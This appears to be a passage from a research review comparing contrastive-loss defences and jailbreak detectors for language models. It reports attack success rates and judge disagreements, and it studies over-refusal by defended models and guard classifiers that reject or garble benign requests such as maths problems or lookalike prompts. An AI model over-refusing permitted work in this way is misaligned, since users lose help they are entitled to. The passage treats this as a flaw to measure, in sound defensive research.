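| Triplet, adversarial | 3.8 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 75.6 | 4.9 |

The triplet defences did best against both text attacks. For embedding-level attacks, the results differed greatly between judges. StrongREJECT counted 12 successes in 41 tasks against circuit breakers, 5 against the plain triplet defence and 2 against the adversarial version. HarmBench counted 37, 27 and 31 respectively, so the adversarial version did slightly worse than RepBend, which had 30.

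Both judges are fine-tuned language models. HarmBench's gives a yes or no, while StrongREJECT's scores harmfulness from 0 to 1, and Simko and colleagues count a score above 0.5 as a successful attack. They think HarmBench's judge relies heavily on a reply's opening words. If a defended model's reply began with an agreement to help and then turned into nonsense, HarmBench's judge would count it as a successful attack, but StrongREJECT's would not.

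StrongREJECT better measures whether an attacker gets usable instructions. HarmBench's figures still matter because they suggest that the defended model often begins to comply and is harmless only because its answer becomes incoherent. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require human labels for the disputed replies.

Attack settings affect the measured success rate as much as the choice of judge does. Zou and colleagues reported a success rate of 9.6% for an embedding-level attack on their Llama model, using HarmBench's judge and checking its verdicts by hand. Simko and colleagues measured 90.2% on the released model with the best of six settings, and 38.7% on average across settings. Averaging also removes most of the differences on HarmBench between RepBend (24.5%), the triplet defence (23.8%) and its adversarial version (24.4%). On StrongREJECT, the averages are 8.5%,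 2.4% and 0.5%, so attacks still succeed less often against both triplet versions than against RepBend.

General ability hardly changed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original Llama scored 75.4%, the triplet version 74.3% and the adversarial version 74.9%. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, stayed within 0.4 points of the original. RepBend lowered the GSM8K score to 49.1%, and the score on a test of truthful written answers from 46.4% to 2.1%. The GSM8K result is hard to reconcile with that of Yousefpour and colleagues, who found that the average over eight ability tests, including GSM8K, fell by only 1.2 points. A drop of 26 points on one test would lower that average by 3.3 points, unless other scores rose. The two groups may have scored the answers differently or used different versions of the model.

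### Which part of the loss helps?

Simko and colleagues also trained versions without some of the terms. The last two columns give embedding-level success rates in percent.

| Harmful activations pulled together | Benign and harmful pushed apart | Adversarial examples | SR | HB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 22.0 | 92.7 |
| yes | no | no | 7.3 | 78.0 |
| yes | yes | no | 12.2 | 65.9 |
| yes | yes | yes | 4.9 | 75.6 |

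Pulling the harmful activations together gave the clearest gain. Adding the term that pushes benign and harmful activations apart raised the count from 3 tasks to 5 on StrongREJECT and lowered it from 32 to 27 on HarmBench. The paper concludes that this term is important, but the differences are small and in opposite directions, so they are weak evidence. The result matters for metric learning in general because only this term compares benign activations with harmful ones.

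The triplet defence worked less well on Mistral-7B, where it used the settings chosen for Llama. Embedding attacks had a success rate of 34.1% against it when scored with StrongREJECT, compared with 41.5% against circuit breakers and 92.7% against the original model. When scored with HarmBench, the attacks succeeded more often against the triplet defence (97.6%) than against circuit breakers (85.4%). Mistral's general ability was almost unchanged. Simko and colleagues suggest that each architecture may need its own tuning.

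### Translation and random capitals

To check whether the defence reaches harmful text in other forms, Simko and colleagues took 159 harmful tasks with answers and translated them into French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Ukrainian. They also made copies with random capital letters. For each version, they measured how far training had moved its activation, and divided by how far training had moved the original's. They kept the smallest ratio for each task and averaged over tasks:

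$$\text{ratio}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{a}\frac{d(v_a,u_a)}{d(v_i,u_i)}.$$

Here $a$ runs over the altered versions of task $i$. If training moved the original by 10, its French version by 9 and its Ukrainian version by 6, the task's ratio would be 0.6. A value near 1 means training moved even the least affected version about as far as the original.

| Defence | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance |
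|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| RepBend | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Triplet without the separating term | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Triplet | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Triplet, adversarial | 0.80 | 0.70 |

For the plain triplet defence, the cosine ratios were 0.98 to 1.00 for French, German and Spanish, 0.95 for Chinese and 0.91 for Ukrainian. Random capitals weakened the effect more than any of these languages did, with a ratio of 0.83.

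The ratio measures how far an activation moved, not whether the model then refused. It also has no benign comparison, so a defence that disrupted every Ukrainian text, including recipes, would score well. Running the same test on translated benign requests would show whether the movement is specific to harmful requests.

### Ordinary dialogues as the benign class

All the benign training pairs came from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations about subjects such as history, art and technology. The harmful pairs came from WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, which also contain harmless prompts that Simko and colleagues did not use. Their method therefore learned the easier task of separating harmful text from everyday conversation, and was not trained to recognise seemingly harmful requests as benign.

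In the worked example, suppose the frozen copy places a lookalike at (9, −1), next to the harmful activation at (9, −2). Training moves the harmful activation by 5 units, and the lookalike will probably move too, because no term in the loss holds it in place. The content of a harmless answer might still keep the model working normally, but if the model's activations for the request are already disrupted, it may never produce that answer.

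Neither the paper nor its appendix includes an over-refusal test. The closest thing is RepBend's answers to three GSM8K problems. RepBend solved one about money spent at an arcade but produced gibberish on one about a hunter killing wolves and one about insects in a garden. Simko and colleagues call these failures over-refusal. They also warn that their own models may become incoherent if they mistake benign input for harmful. Running the triplet models on XSTest and OR-Bench would show how often this happens.

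Yousefpour and colleagues measured over-refusal in related defences. They trained RepBend on harmless prompts from WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak as well as UltraChat, and retrained circuit breakers in their own set-up. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B in percent.

| Model | Compliance, XSTest | Compliance, benign WildJailbreak | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1 | 92.0 | 34.0 |
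| Circuit breakers, as released | 85.8 | 52.4 | 8.0 |
| Circuit breakers, retrained | 84.4 | 89.2 | 8.6 |
| RepBend | 84.1 | 89.2 | 3.1 |

Circuit-breaker training appears to do little harm to the released model's compliance on XSTest, but Zou and colleagues had included XSTest in the benign training data. On WildJailbreak's benign prompts, the model's compliance fell by almost 40 points. The retrained version lost only three points, probably because of its different training data, though other settings may also have contributed. Its score may also be inflated because the training and test prompts came from the same collection. RepBend reduced compliance on these prompts more in a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, from 98.8% to 82.8%.

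To build DeepAlign's training data, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025, *Align in Depth*) had a model rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one with similar wording, then answer the harmless version. The difference between the frozen model's activations for the harmless and harmful versions gives a direction towards safety. One loss term steers the trained model in that direction, even after the first words of a harmful answer, and another preserves its activations for the harmless version. In Llama-3-8B, the training reduced refusals on OR-Bench from 11.9% to 10.1% and the success rate of GCG attacks from 30.2% to 0.8%. The circuit-breaker model refused 53.7% of OR-Bench requests. Replacing the harmless answers with refusals made the model much easier to attack, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal in the resulting model, so the separate effect of the matched examples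 on over-refusal is unknown. The published version, *Bleeding Pathways* (2026), extended the tests to nine attacks and reported error rates on difficult benign requests up to 3.5% lower.

CRAFT applies a margin loss to a reasoning model's chain of thought. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment*, label each chain as safe, unsafe or needing a rethink, and give each label a prototype. After this contrastive stage, reinforcement learning rewards chains near the safe prototype, safe final answers, and agreement between the two. On JailbreakBench, with Llama Guard as the judge, the harmfulness score of final answers fell from 0.358 to 0.051 in Qwen3-4B-Thinking and from 0.438 to 0.004 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Without the contrastive stage, Qwen's average harmfulness over two test suites rose from 0.099 to 0.423, but that change also removed two of the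 three rewards. Removing either of those two rewards alone raised it to 0.353 or 0.371, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the margin loss. Luo and colleagues found that training only on safety data caused over-refusal, so they added benign prompts, but they then tested mathematics and coding, which can't show whether those prompts worked.

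## Do contrastive embeddings detect harmful requests better than an ordinary classifier?

In the most direct comparison, an ordinary classifier was slightly more accurate than a prototype method on data similar to the training data, and slightly less accurate on other data. But both methods used the same contrastively trained vectors, so this comparison doesn't show whether contrastive training beats ordinary training. Work in this area uses the loss to train a separate detector that blocks the requests it flags, and leaves the answering model unchanged. The detector can therefore add wrong refusals but can't remove those the model already makes.

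### Prototypes in a sentence encoder

*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026) started with all-mpnet-base-v2, a general-purpose encoder that turns a text into one vector, its embedding. The encoder is separate from any language model, so the results are not evidence about a language model's activations.

They tuned the encoder with CoSENT, a loss that ranks pairs of texts. Two harmful texts or two benign ones form a positive pair, and one of each forms a negative pair. If $s_p$ and $s_n$ are the cosine similarities of a positive and a negative pair, and $\lambda$ is a scale, the loss for a batch is

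$$L=\log\Big(1+\sum_p\sum_n e^{\lambda(s_n-s_p)}\Big).$$

Unlike the triplet loss, CoSENT can compare a positive pair with a negative pair that has a different anchor. In the earlier example, where two anchors both satisfy a triplet margin of 0.3, CoSENT would also compare the first anchor's similarity to its positive (0.5) with the second anchor's similarity to its negative (0.4) and push the two values apart. This makes it easier to use one similarity threshold for all pairs.

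After tuning, the k-means algorithm divides each class into 4 to 12 clusters, and the centre of each cluster becomes a prototype. Let $d_h$ and $d_b$ be a new text's cosine distances to the nearest harmful and the nearest benign prototype. The harmfulness score is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{(d_h-d_b)/T}},$$

where $T$ is a temperature. A text at distances of 0.2 and 0.9 scores 0.80 if the temperature is 0.5. The detector, called JDPI, flags a text if its score reaches a threshold, which Qiu and Li chose on validation data along with the temperature.

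JDPI was compared with logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, on the same tuned embeddings. JDPI would also be a linear probe if it had only one prototype per class, as ArcFace almost is with two classes. The prototypes would then determine JDPI's weights, whereas logistic regression can learn any weights. Using several prototypes per class lets JDPI's decision boundary bend.

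The table gives accuracy in percent on four datasets. WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak contain single prompts, BeaverTails contains questions with answers, and TomGibbs contains attacks that use word-substitution ciphers.

| Dataset | JDPI, original encoder | JDPI, tuned encoder | Classifier, tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 79.32 | 94.13 | 94.43 |
| WildJailbreak | 78.70 | 95.24 | 95.54 |
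| BeaverTails | 71.34 | 80.48 | 82.24 |
| TomGibbs | 71.76 | 89.73 | 95.31 |

Tuning raised JDPI's accuracy by 9.1 to 18.0 points and the classifier's by 3.75 to 12.59 points. On each of the first two datasets, the classifier leads by 0.30 points, or about 24 of 8,154 test prompts and 36 of 12,006. Qiu and Li used a single random seed, so another run might reverse these small leads. The leads on the other two datasets are too large to attribute to the choice of seed.

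JDPI needed 66 to 75% fewer labelled examples than logistic regression, because logistic regression learned from a separate training set of up to 36,000 texts. Logistic regression could also be trained on the smaller set that supplied JDPI's prototypes, but Qiu and Li don't report that test, so the difference may come from how they divided the data. JDPI beat Llama Guard 3 by 9 to 24 points, but that comparison is also uneven, because they adapted JDPI to each dataset and used Llama Guard as released.

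Another experiment gives weak evidence against using finer classes. After the first stage, Qiu and Li clustered the harmful texts with k-means and trained the encoder to separate the clusters from each other and from benign texts. On WildGuardMix, five rounds of this raised the silhouette score of the harmful clusters, where 1 means tight and well separated, from 0.22 to 0.89. But the silhouette score for harmful against benign texts fell from 0.91 to 0.47, and JDPI's AUROC fell from 0.986 to 0.961. The classifier's AUROC fell less, from 0.987 to 0.979. The evidence is weak because the k-means clusters may not match real kinds of harm.

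### Other datasets and longer conversations

Qiu and Li also trained each detector on one dataset and tested it on the other three, giving 12 train-test pairs. JDPI's accuracy averaged 71.92%, against 70.33% for the classifier. JDPI wrongly flagged 32.63% of benign texts, compared with 47.31% for the classifier, but missed 26.05% of harmful ones, compared with 16.74%.

Most of the gain comes from the three transfers that start from TomGibbs, the smallest dataset. The classifier trained on TomGibbs flagged 72 to 91% of benign texts in the other datasets, so its threshold was far too low. In the other nine transfers, JDPI's average lead is only 0.2 points. Average AUROC over all 12 transfers was almost the same for both methods, at 0.769 for JDPI and 0.764 for the classifier. JDPI therefore mostly struck a different balance between false alarms and misses, and raising the classifier's threshold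 would have had a similar effect.

The effect of a threshold is even clearer in the multi-turn test. Each detector read TomGibbs conversations one user turn at a time, along with the earlier turns, and a conversation counted as blocked if any turn was flagged. JDPI reached 89.29% accuracy. The classifier flagged every conversation, so its accuracy, 63.39%, was simply the share of conversations that were harmful.

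Both detectors used thresholds that Qiu and Li had chosen for complete prompts. Checking every turn gives a detector more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 10% of benign texts and its mistakes are independent, it will flag 57% of benign conversations with eight turns. Real mistakes aren't independent, but the share of benign conversations flagged still rises with each turn. The first few turns are also fragments, which may score differently from the complete prompts used to set the thresholds.

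Results from earlier rounds of training support this explanation. Before the extra clustering rounds, JDPI also flagged every conversation, with a threshold of 0.25. Its threshold was 0.60 after the fifth round. After the fourth round, the classifier was more accurate on conversations than JDPI, at 87.61% against 83.48%. The classifier's accuracy on conversations then dropped by 24 points in the fifth round. Its AUROC on complete prompts stayed at 0.958, so its ability to rank prompts had hardly changed and the drop probably came from the threshold. JDPI's 26-point lead is real for the fifth-round encoder, but it is poor evidence that prototypes handle conversations better.

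The same test includes 160 seemingly harmful conversations, which use toxic vocabulary for benign goals. JDPI flagged 45% of them and none of the 168 fully benign conversations. So even JDPI, the better of the two detectors, still responded strongly to vocabulary.

### When a detector learns only what is normal

A one-class detector learns from benign examples alone and flags inputs that are far from them. In principle, this lets it catch new kinds of attacks, but it can also flag harmless inputs that differ from its training data.

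*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this by testing JailDAM, a jailbreak detector for models that read both images and text. JailDAM trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on benign examples. It treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of an attack. The average error was 0.099 for familiar benign inputs, 0.158 for attacks, and 0.166 for harmless questions about medical scans, which were absent from the training data. When Hua and colleagues added these questions and some text-only instructions to the test, JailDAM's AUROC fell from 0.913 to 0.706.

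Adding a second autoencoder trained on harmful examples, and scoring inputs by the difference between the two reconstruction errors, raised AUROC from 0.789 to 0.915 on a harder test with unfamiliar harmful and harmless inputs. This should help with the medical questions, for example, because both autoencoders would reconstruct them badly and the two errors would roughly cancel.

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) defends the one-class approach, using a detector that learns only from safe text. The paper reports 75% fewer over-refusals on OR-Bench than with traditional methods. On most of its other benchmarks, though, the safe test prompts come from the same collections as the training data and the harmful ones come from elsewhere, so a detector that only recognised those collections would do well.

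*Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) provides stronger evidence that one-class detectors don't always mistake novelty for harm. It tested a one-class detector on benign exam questions far from the detector's training topics. The questions scored about the same as familiar benign prompts and well below attacks. Adding unsafe training examples didn't consistently improve the results. These results may differ from JailDAM's because the vectors contain little information about topic, so a new topic doesn't look unusual. When the vectors do reflect topic, a one-class detector can mistake a new topic for harm, and its training can't correct that error.

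### Measuring distance to both classes

Hua and colleagues propose Representational Contrastive Scoring, which uses a vision-language model's own activations at the last token. To choose a layer, they ran 100 pairs of similar prompts through the model, with one benign and one harmful prompt in each pair. In one pair, the benign prompt asks how to snipe the best deals on Shopee, an online shop, and the harmful one asks how to snipe a person there. In LLaVA, a 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, the paired prompts were farthest apart around layers 14 to 16, which adds to the evidence for middle layers.

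A small network, the only part that is trained, then compresses each activation from 4,096 numbers to 256. Its loss has two terms. The first resembles the pairwise contrastive loss, but its classes are the datasets the examples came from. The second pushes the average harmful vector and the average benign vector apart until the distance between them reaches a margin.

The first way to score a new input uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to how widely a cluster spreads in each direction. For a cluster with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records that spread,

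$$D(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}.$$

In the earlier example, each vector has one number for harm, near 0.1 or −0.1, and one for topic. Suppose the standard deviations are 0.05 and 5, and the topic number averages 0. A harmful request at (0.1, 10) is about 10 away from both means in Euclidean distance, but its Mahalanobis distance is 2 from the harmful mean and 4.5 from the benign one. Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to differences in topic because both clusters vary so much in that direction. In a test by Ganguly and colleagues on safe and toxic text, Mahalanobis distance from the safe mean had an AUROC of 0.944, while Euclidean distance had an AUROC of 0.733.

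Hua and colleagues fit one cluster to each training dataset. A request's score is its distance to the nearest benign cluster minus its distance to the nearest harmful one, so the example request scores about 2.5.

The second score assumes nothing about the shape of the clusters. It is the distance to the 50th-nearest benign training example minus the distance to the 50th-nearest harmful one. Using the 50th neighbour instead of the first limits the influence of a few odd or mislabelled examples.

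Hua and colleagues justify both scores with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, under which the test that catches the most harmful inputs at a given false alarm rate is one that thresholds the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the input's probability among harmful inputs divided by its probability among benign ones. The scores are sensible approximations, but the lemma doesn't make them optimal, because neither always ranks inputs in the same order as the ratio. For bell-shaped clusters of equal spread, the logarithm of the ratio is half the difference between the *squared* Mahalanobis distances. An input at distances of 3 from the benign cluster and 1 from the harmful cluster has a score of 2 and a log ratio of 4. An input at distances of 11 and 10 has a lower score, 1, but a higher log ratio, 10.5.

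### Results on unseen attacks and benign inputs

The test used benign datasets that were not in the training data, and its attacks included a type that Hua and colleagues had held out, in which the harmful request appears as text in an image. The table gives averages over 20 runs for one middle layer of each model.

| Model | Score | Attacks caught | Benign inputs flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
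| LLaVA-7B | Nearest neighbour | 94.1% | 10.1% | 0.977 |
| LLaVA-7B | Mahalanobis | 97.2% | 15.2% | 0.986 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Nearest neighbour | 96.3% | 18.7% | 0.961 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Mahalanobis | 98.2% | 24.2% | 0.981 |
| InternVL3-8B | Nearest neighbour | 97.5% | 15.5% | 0.926 |
| InternVL3-8B | Mahalanobis | 95.2% | 17.0% | 0.962 |

The best earlier detectors that use each model's own activations, gradients or replies had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90, but they raised many false alarms for detectors with AUROCs that high. Hua and colleagues had set the thresholds on data like the training data, and they did not suit the new benign inputs.

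The overall false alarm rate is also weak evidence of how often a detector flags seemingly harmful requests. XSTest's 250 benign prompts made up a quarter of the benign test set. If every false alarm were on these prompts, LLaVA's nearest-neighbour score would have flagged 40% of them and Qwen's Mahalanobis score 97%. The true rates are probably lower, but Hua and colleagues don't report them by dataset.

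Success on one unseen attack doesn't guarantee success on others. Against attacks that spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking turns, accuracy was only 11.2% when training included no examples of them. Accuracy rose sharply with five to ten examples, which helps a developer who has already noticed the attack.

On LLaVA, removing the loss term that groups examples by dataset lowered the Mahalanobis score's AUROC from 0.988 to 0.924. Removing instead the term that separates harmful from benign examples lowered it to 0.906. Unlike Qiu and Li's results, these favour finer classes, possibly because Hua and colleagues trained both terms together and gave the harmful–benign term five times the weight, so the finer grouping could not easily undo the separation between harmful and benign.

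### The missing comparison

Neither study includes the obvious control, which is to train the same network on the same examples with cross-entropy. This standard classification loss penalises the model for giving the correct label a low probability. Qiu and Li compare a tuned encoder with an untuned one, which shows that training on safety labels helps, but cross-entropy might have helped as much or more.

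Hua and colleagues don't compare their contrastive embeddings with an ordinary classifier trained on the same activations. Their only logistic classifier uses embeddings from FLAVA, a separate model, and it reached an AUROC of 0.617. They conclude that detection needs the target model's own activations, but their method differs from this baseline in both its input vectors and its training. A linear probe on LLaVA's layer 16 activations would have separated the two effects. The activations account for much of the result, because the nearest-neighbour score reached an AUROC of 0.961 on LLaVA's raw activations and 0.977 after the learned compression. The compression mattered more in InternVL, where it raised AUROC from 0.846 to 0.930.

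*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tests part of this question. It compared a linear probe with MTK, which ranks a prompt's nearest harmful and benign reference examples at each layer, on four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Both detectors used the same 1,600 reference prompts. Neither used a contrastive loss, so the comparison tests neighbour scoring but not contrastive training. With thresholds set on real users' prompts to allow 5% false alarms, MTK caught an average of 62% of attacks and the probe 57%. At 1% false alarms, MTK caught 21% and the probe 31%. The 1% result matters more when nearly all traffic is benign.

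Tehabsim and colleagues set both detectors' thresholds to allow 5% false alarms on a curated collection of instructions. At those thresholds, MTK flagged 12 to 27% of real users' benign prompts, and the probe flagged 12 to 20%. The choice of reference examples also changed which attacks MTK detected.

A study from another field suggests what the missing control might show. *Cluster Purge Loss* (2025) trained a model to recognise altered programs that still behave like the original. Adding a contrastive term to cross-entropy raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.96 points in the best of 42 settings. Picking the best of so many settings tends to exaggerate a gain. The effect on harmful requests could be larger or smaller, but a gain of about a point would be far below the 9 to 18 points that Qiu and Li measured against an untuned encoder.

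## Does the gain come from the loss or from the training examples?

Most of the gains described so far come from experiments that changed the loss and the training examples together. Lu and colleagues compared DCR with ordinary fine-tuning that included the same 250 XSTest lookalikes, but the lookalikes made up about 1% of the fine-tuning data and about half of every contrastive batch, so their share changed along with the loss. Simko and colleagues removed terms from their triplet loss, but every version still used a distance-based loss. Chen and colleagues found a small gain from adding a contrastive loss to fixed data, but they didn't test whether cross-entropy on the same labels, at the same layer, would have done as well.

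### A warning from image retrieval

Researchers in image retrieval had the same problem. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found that many papers proposing new losses had changed other things too. One widely cited paper from 2017 used a stronger pretrained network than its competitors. Most papers chose their settings using test accuracy. The older losses also looked worse than they were, partly because an often-cited implementation used only a small fraction of the pairs in each batch and a triplet margin of 1, when the best value is around 0.1.

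Musgrave and colleagues retrained the same network with 13 losses, keeping the vector size, batch size and image cropping the same. For each loss, they used an automatic search to try 50 settings on half of the classes. They used the other half only for testing and averaged the results of ten runs. The table gives the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour belonged to the same class.

| Training | Birds | Cars | Products |
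|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network only | 51.1 | 46.9 | 50.7 |
| Pairwise contrastive loss | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet loss | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| Cross-entropy without a margin | 65.7 | 83.2 | 75.7 |
| CosFace | 67.3 | 85.5 | 75.8 |
| ArcFace | 67.5 | 85.4 | 76.2 |

Training with any of these losses added at least 13 points. Adding ArcFace's margin to cross-entropy raised the score by another 0.5 to 2.3 points when the vectors of four trained models were joined. With only one model's vectors, ArcFace scored slightly below cross-entropy on cars and products. Papers had often claimed relative improvements of more than 100% over the pairwise loss, but when the models were retrained, losses from 2006 and 2019 performed about equally well.

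The comparison didn't include Circle loss and tested only classes absent from training. A margin probably adds less when there are two fixed labels.

Later studies mostly support this finding. *Revisiting Training Strategies and Generalization Performance in Deep Metric Learning* (Roth, Milbich and colleagues, 2020) also found that the losses differed much less than the literature indicated. Some newer methods still perform well when retested. *Learning Intra-Batch Connections for Deep Metric Learning* (2021) reports that, under Musgrave and colleagues' rules, its method gave the best results on cars and two product collections and competitive results on birds. *Realigned Softmax Warping for Deep Metric Learning* (2024) retested a few losses in a similar way but left a full check of recent ones to others.

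Changing the training images can matter far more than changing the loss. *On Background Bias in Deep Metric Learning* (2022) tested models on product photographs with altered backgrounds, using a retrieval score from 0 to 100. Training with the pairwise loss gave a score of 4.2, and training with the triplet loss gave 6.1. Varying the backgrounds in the training images raised the pairwise score to 24.1, although the score on unaltered photographs fell from 38.0 to 31.5.

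Theory also gives a reason to expect similar results. Suppose a network can place its vectors anywhere on a sphere, and all classes are equally common. According to *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2021), cross-entropy with a penalty on large weights then places the classes as far apart as possible, with equal distances between them. *Integrating Prior Knowledge in Contrastive Learning with Kernel* (2022) proves the same for a loss that pushes class averages apart. With two classes, both losses place the classes at opposite points. Any practical difference must come from training that stops before the classes reach those points, or from how the network treats new requests.

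### Matched examples with an ordinary loss

Two systems from 2026 use matched harmful and benign examples without a metric loss. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model from Astroware AI. Its developers divided harmful requests into narrow subcategories, such as using accelerants for arson. For each one, they generated benign mirrors with the same topic and vocabulary but a legitimate purpose, such as analysing a fire investigation report. They used ordinary cross-entropy to train the model on the resulting data, which included 155,769 mirrors.

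Across seven test collections, the 0.8-billion-parameter version of HaloGuard wrongly flagged 4.3% of benign prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. Its average F1 score was 90.9, compared with 87.0 for the best of the other open guards tested. This shows that an ordinary loss can produce a low false alarm rate, but the developers don't report a version trained without the mirrors, so the mirrors' effect on that rate is unknown. The training data also included everyday prompts, disguised attacks and translations into 46 languages. For four of the seven tests, the developers had imitated the style of the matching training sets, which may have helped too.

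In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of matched examples. They trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political persuasion but answer factual questions about politics. The two prompts in each pair concern the same event or institution but request different acts. In one pair, the benign prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in the 2020 refugee policy, and the harmful one tells the model to argue that its enforcement was malicious. They used cross-entropy on refusals for harmful prompts, and for benign prompts they penalised the model for moving away from its original word probabilities.

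Adding about 5,000 benign prompts from such pairs cut false refusals on held-out pairs from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of the harmful prompts fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. López-Ávila and colleagues then repeated the test on two models whose training data already included 5,000 general benign prompts. The table gives refusal rates in percent.

| Model | Benign prompts from pairs | Held-out pairs, benign | Held-out pairs, harmful | XSTest, safe |
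|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | not included | 53.0 | 90.6 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | included | 4.6 | 87.8 | 13.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | not included | 82.0 | 85.3 | 18.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | included | 28.7 | 81.0 | 19.2 |

Training on general benign prompts left many false refusals. Training on prompts close to the policy boundary removed most of them, without a distance-based loss. False refusals fell by about 50 points, while results from different random seeds varied by at most 6.5 points. But the improvement did not carry over to XSTest, where refusals of safe prompts hardly changed. The same generator wrote the training and test pairs. In the published examples, the benign prompts are questions and the harmful ones are instructions to advocate or argue, so a model could do well by attending to the form of the request.

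### Adding a contrastive term to fixed data

In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) come closest to changing only the loss. They rewrote each of 1,000 safety cases in several formats, including a single prompt, a conversation and the log of an AI agent, and then trained a guard model with 0.6 billion parameters. Averaged over three tests, training on the new data with cross-entropy raised the F1 score by 32 points, from 23.6 to 55.7, and adding a supervised contrastive term raised it another 13.5 points, to 69.2.

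However, the contrastive term also used information that cross-entropy didn't have about which versions came from the same case. It treated only versions of the same case as positives, and it pushed two different unsafe cases apart just as it pushed an unsafe case away from a safe one. Pham and colleagues also tried a penalty for inconsistent predictions across versions, which pushes nothing apart, and found it competitive. Losses based on class prototypes did much worse. The benefit may therefore come mostly from the information about which examples match. The tests didn't measure false alarms on seemingly harmful requests separately.

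### Wrong and disputed labels

Label errors affect a larger share of pairs than of examples. A pair is mislabeled if exactly one of its two labels is wrong. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, 18% of pairs are mislabeled ($2\times0.1\times0.9$).

A margin loss also pushes hardest on many of these pairs. Suppose a benign lookalike is mislabelled "harmful" and has a similarity of 0.95 to a correctly labelled lookalike. With a margin of 0.25 and a scale of 16, Sun and colleagues' Circle loss pushes this pair apart more than 900 times as hard as a correctly labelled negative pair with a similarity of 0.70 in the same batch. With the weights in Lu and colleagues' appendix, the ratio is about 155.

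Cross-entropy also pushes hardest on examples that seem mislabelled, but the difference is smaller. Its push on an example's score is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives the stated label. If that probability is 5%, the push is 0.95, less than twice the push of 0.5 for an example at 50%.

Choosing less hard negatives offers some protection against wrong labels. *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* (2026) combines cross-entropy with a triplet loss and uses only semi-hard negatives. That would usually skip the mislabelled lookalike, which is closer to the anchor than most positives. But it could also skip "kill a person" as a negative for "kill a Python process", because the two may well be closer to each other than either is to a positive on another topic. Distance alone can't distinguish a wrong label from the most useful kind of training example,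 so someone has to check the labels.

Wrong labels seem to be common near the boundary. HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 cases in which their model disagreed with a benchmark. They judged the benchmark wrong in 51.5% and the model wrong in 45.6%, and considered the remaining 2.9% ambiguous. Where the benchmark labelled a prompt harmful and the model did not, they judged the benchmark wrong in 77% of cases, including "Tell me a joke about men". The developers had an interest in finding the benchmark wrong and judged by their own policy, so some of these errors are differences of policy. Still, training with a margin loss on such labels would push that joke request away from other requests for jokes.

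Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldCLIP*, measured how wrong labels affect a model that maps images and captions to a common space. When they labelled every machine-generated image and caption "unsafe", 47.7% of the generated pairs had at least one wrong label. This over-labelling raised the share of unsafe text queries for which the top result was a harmful image from 3.5% to 14.1%.

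One response is to use soft labels. If 60% of raters call a request harmful, cross-entropy can use 0.6 as its target, so the loss is lowest when the classifier's probability is 0.6. A margin loss has to treat two requests as alike or different, but it could weight each pair by the chance that their labels match. For two requests with 60% ratings, that chance is 52% if the labels are independent. DCR, HaloGuard and UniGuard all train on fixed labels, so they don't show whether soft labels work.

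Another option is to leave disputed requests out of the training pairs and let the deployed system abstain on them. Qwen3Guard, another guard model, has a "controversial" label for this purpose, and HaloGuard's developers suggest sending uncertain prompts to a larger model or a person. The number of cases that need review depends on whether the model's confidence is reliable. UniGuard deferred 22 to 27% of cases when its training included a term that penalises misplaced confidence, and 58 to 66% when it did not. The version trained without the term was more accurate on the cases it did not defer.

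López-Ávila and colleagues call the line between persuasion and information "a normative deployment choice". If developers include the policy in the model's input, as Pham and colleagues do, the same question under two policies becomes two different inputs. Their activations can then differ, and opposite labels no longer conflict. Including the policy doesn't help when the right answer under a single policy depends on an intention the user hasn't stated.

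### An experiment that would separate the two effects

Poppi and colleagues tested every combination of two training sets and two training objectives. The share of unsafe text queries that returned a harmful image was 62.9% with the old data and objective, 34.5% with only the objective changed, 34.9% with only the data changed, and 3.5% with both changed. Their new objective also used more detailed labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, but the same design would suit a study of harmful requests well.

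DCR is a convenient starting point because its first stage takes less than a minute. One training set would contain 375 harmful requests and 375 lookalikes on unrelated topics. The other would contain the same harmful requests, each with its own benign mirror. Researchers would train on each set with three losses at the same middle layer:

- Circle loss
- cross-entropy, through a linear probe that also updates the layers below it
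- cross-entropy through the same probe, with an angular margin

Comparing the two probes would isolate the effect of the margin, and comparing either with Circle loss would show whether training on comparisons between examples adds anything. All versions should train for the same number of updates on the same batches, with both halves of each matched pair in the same batch.

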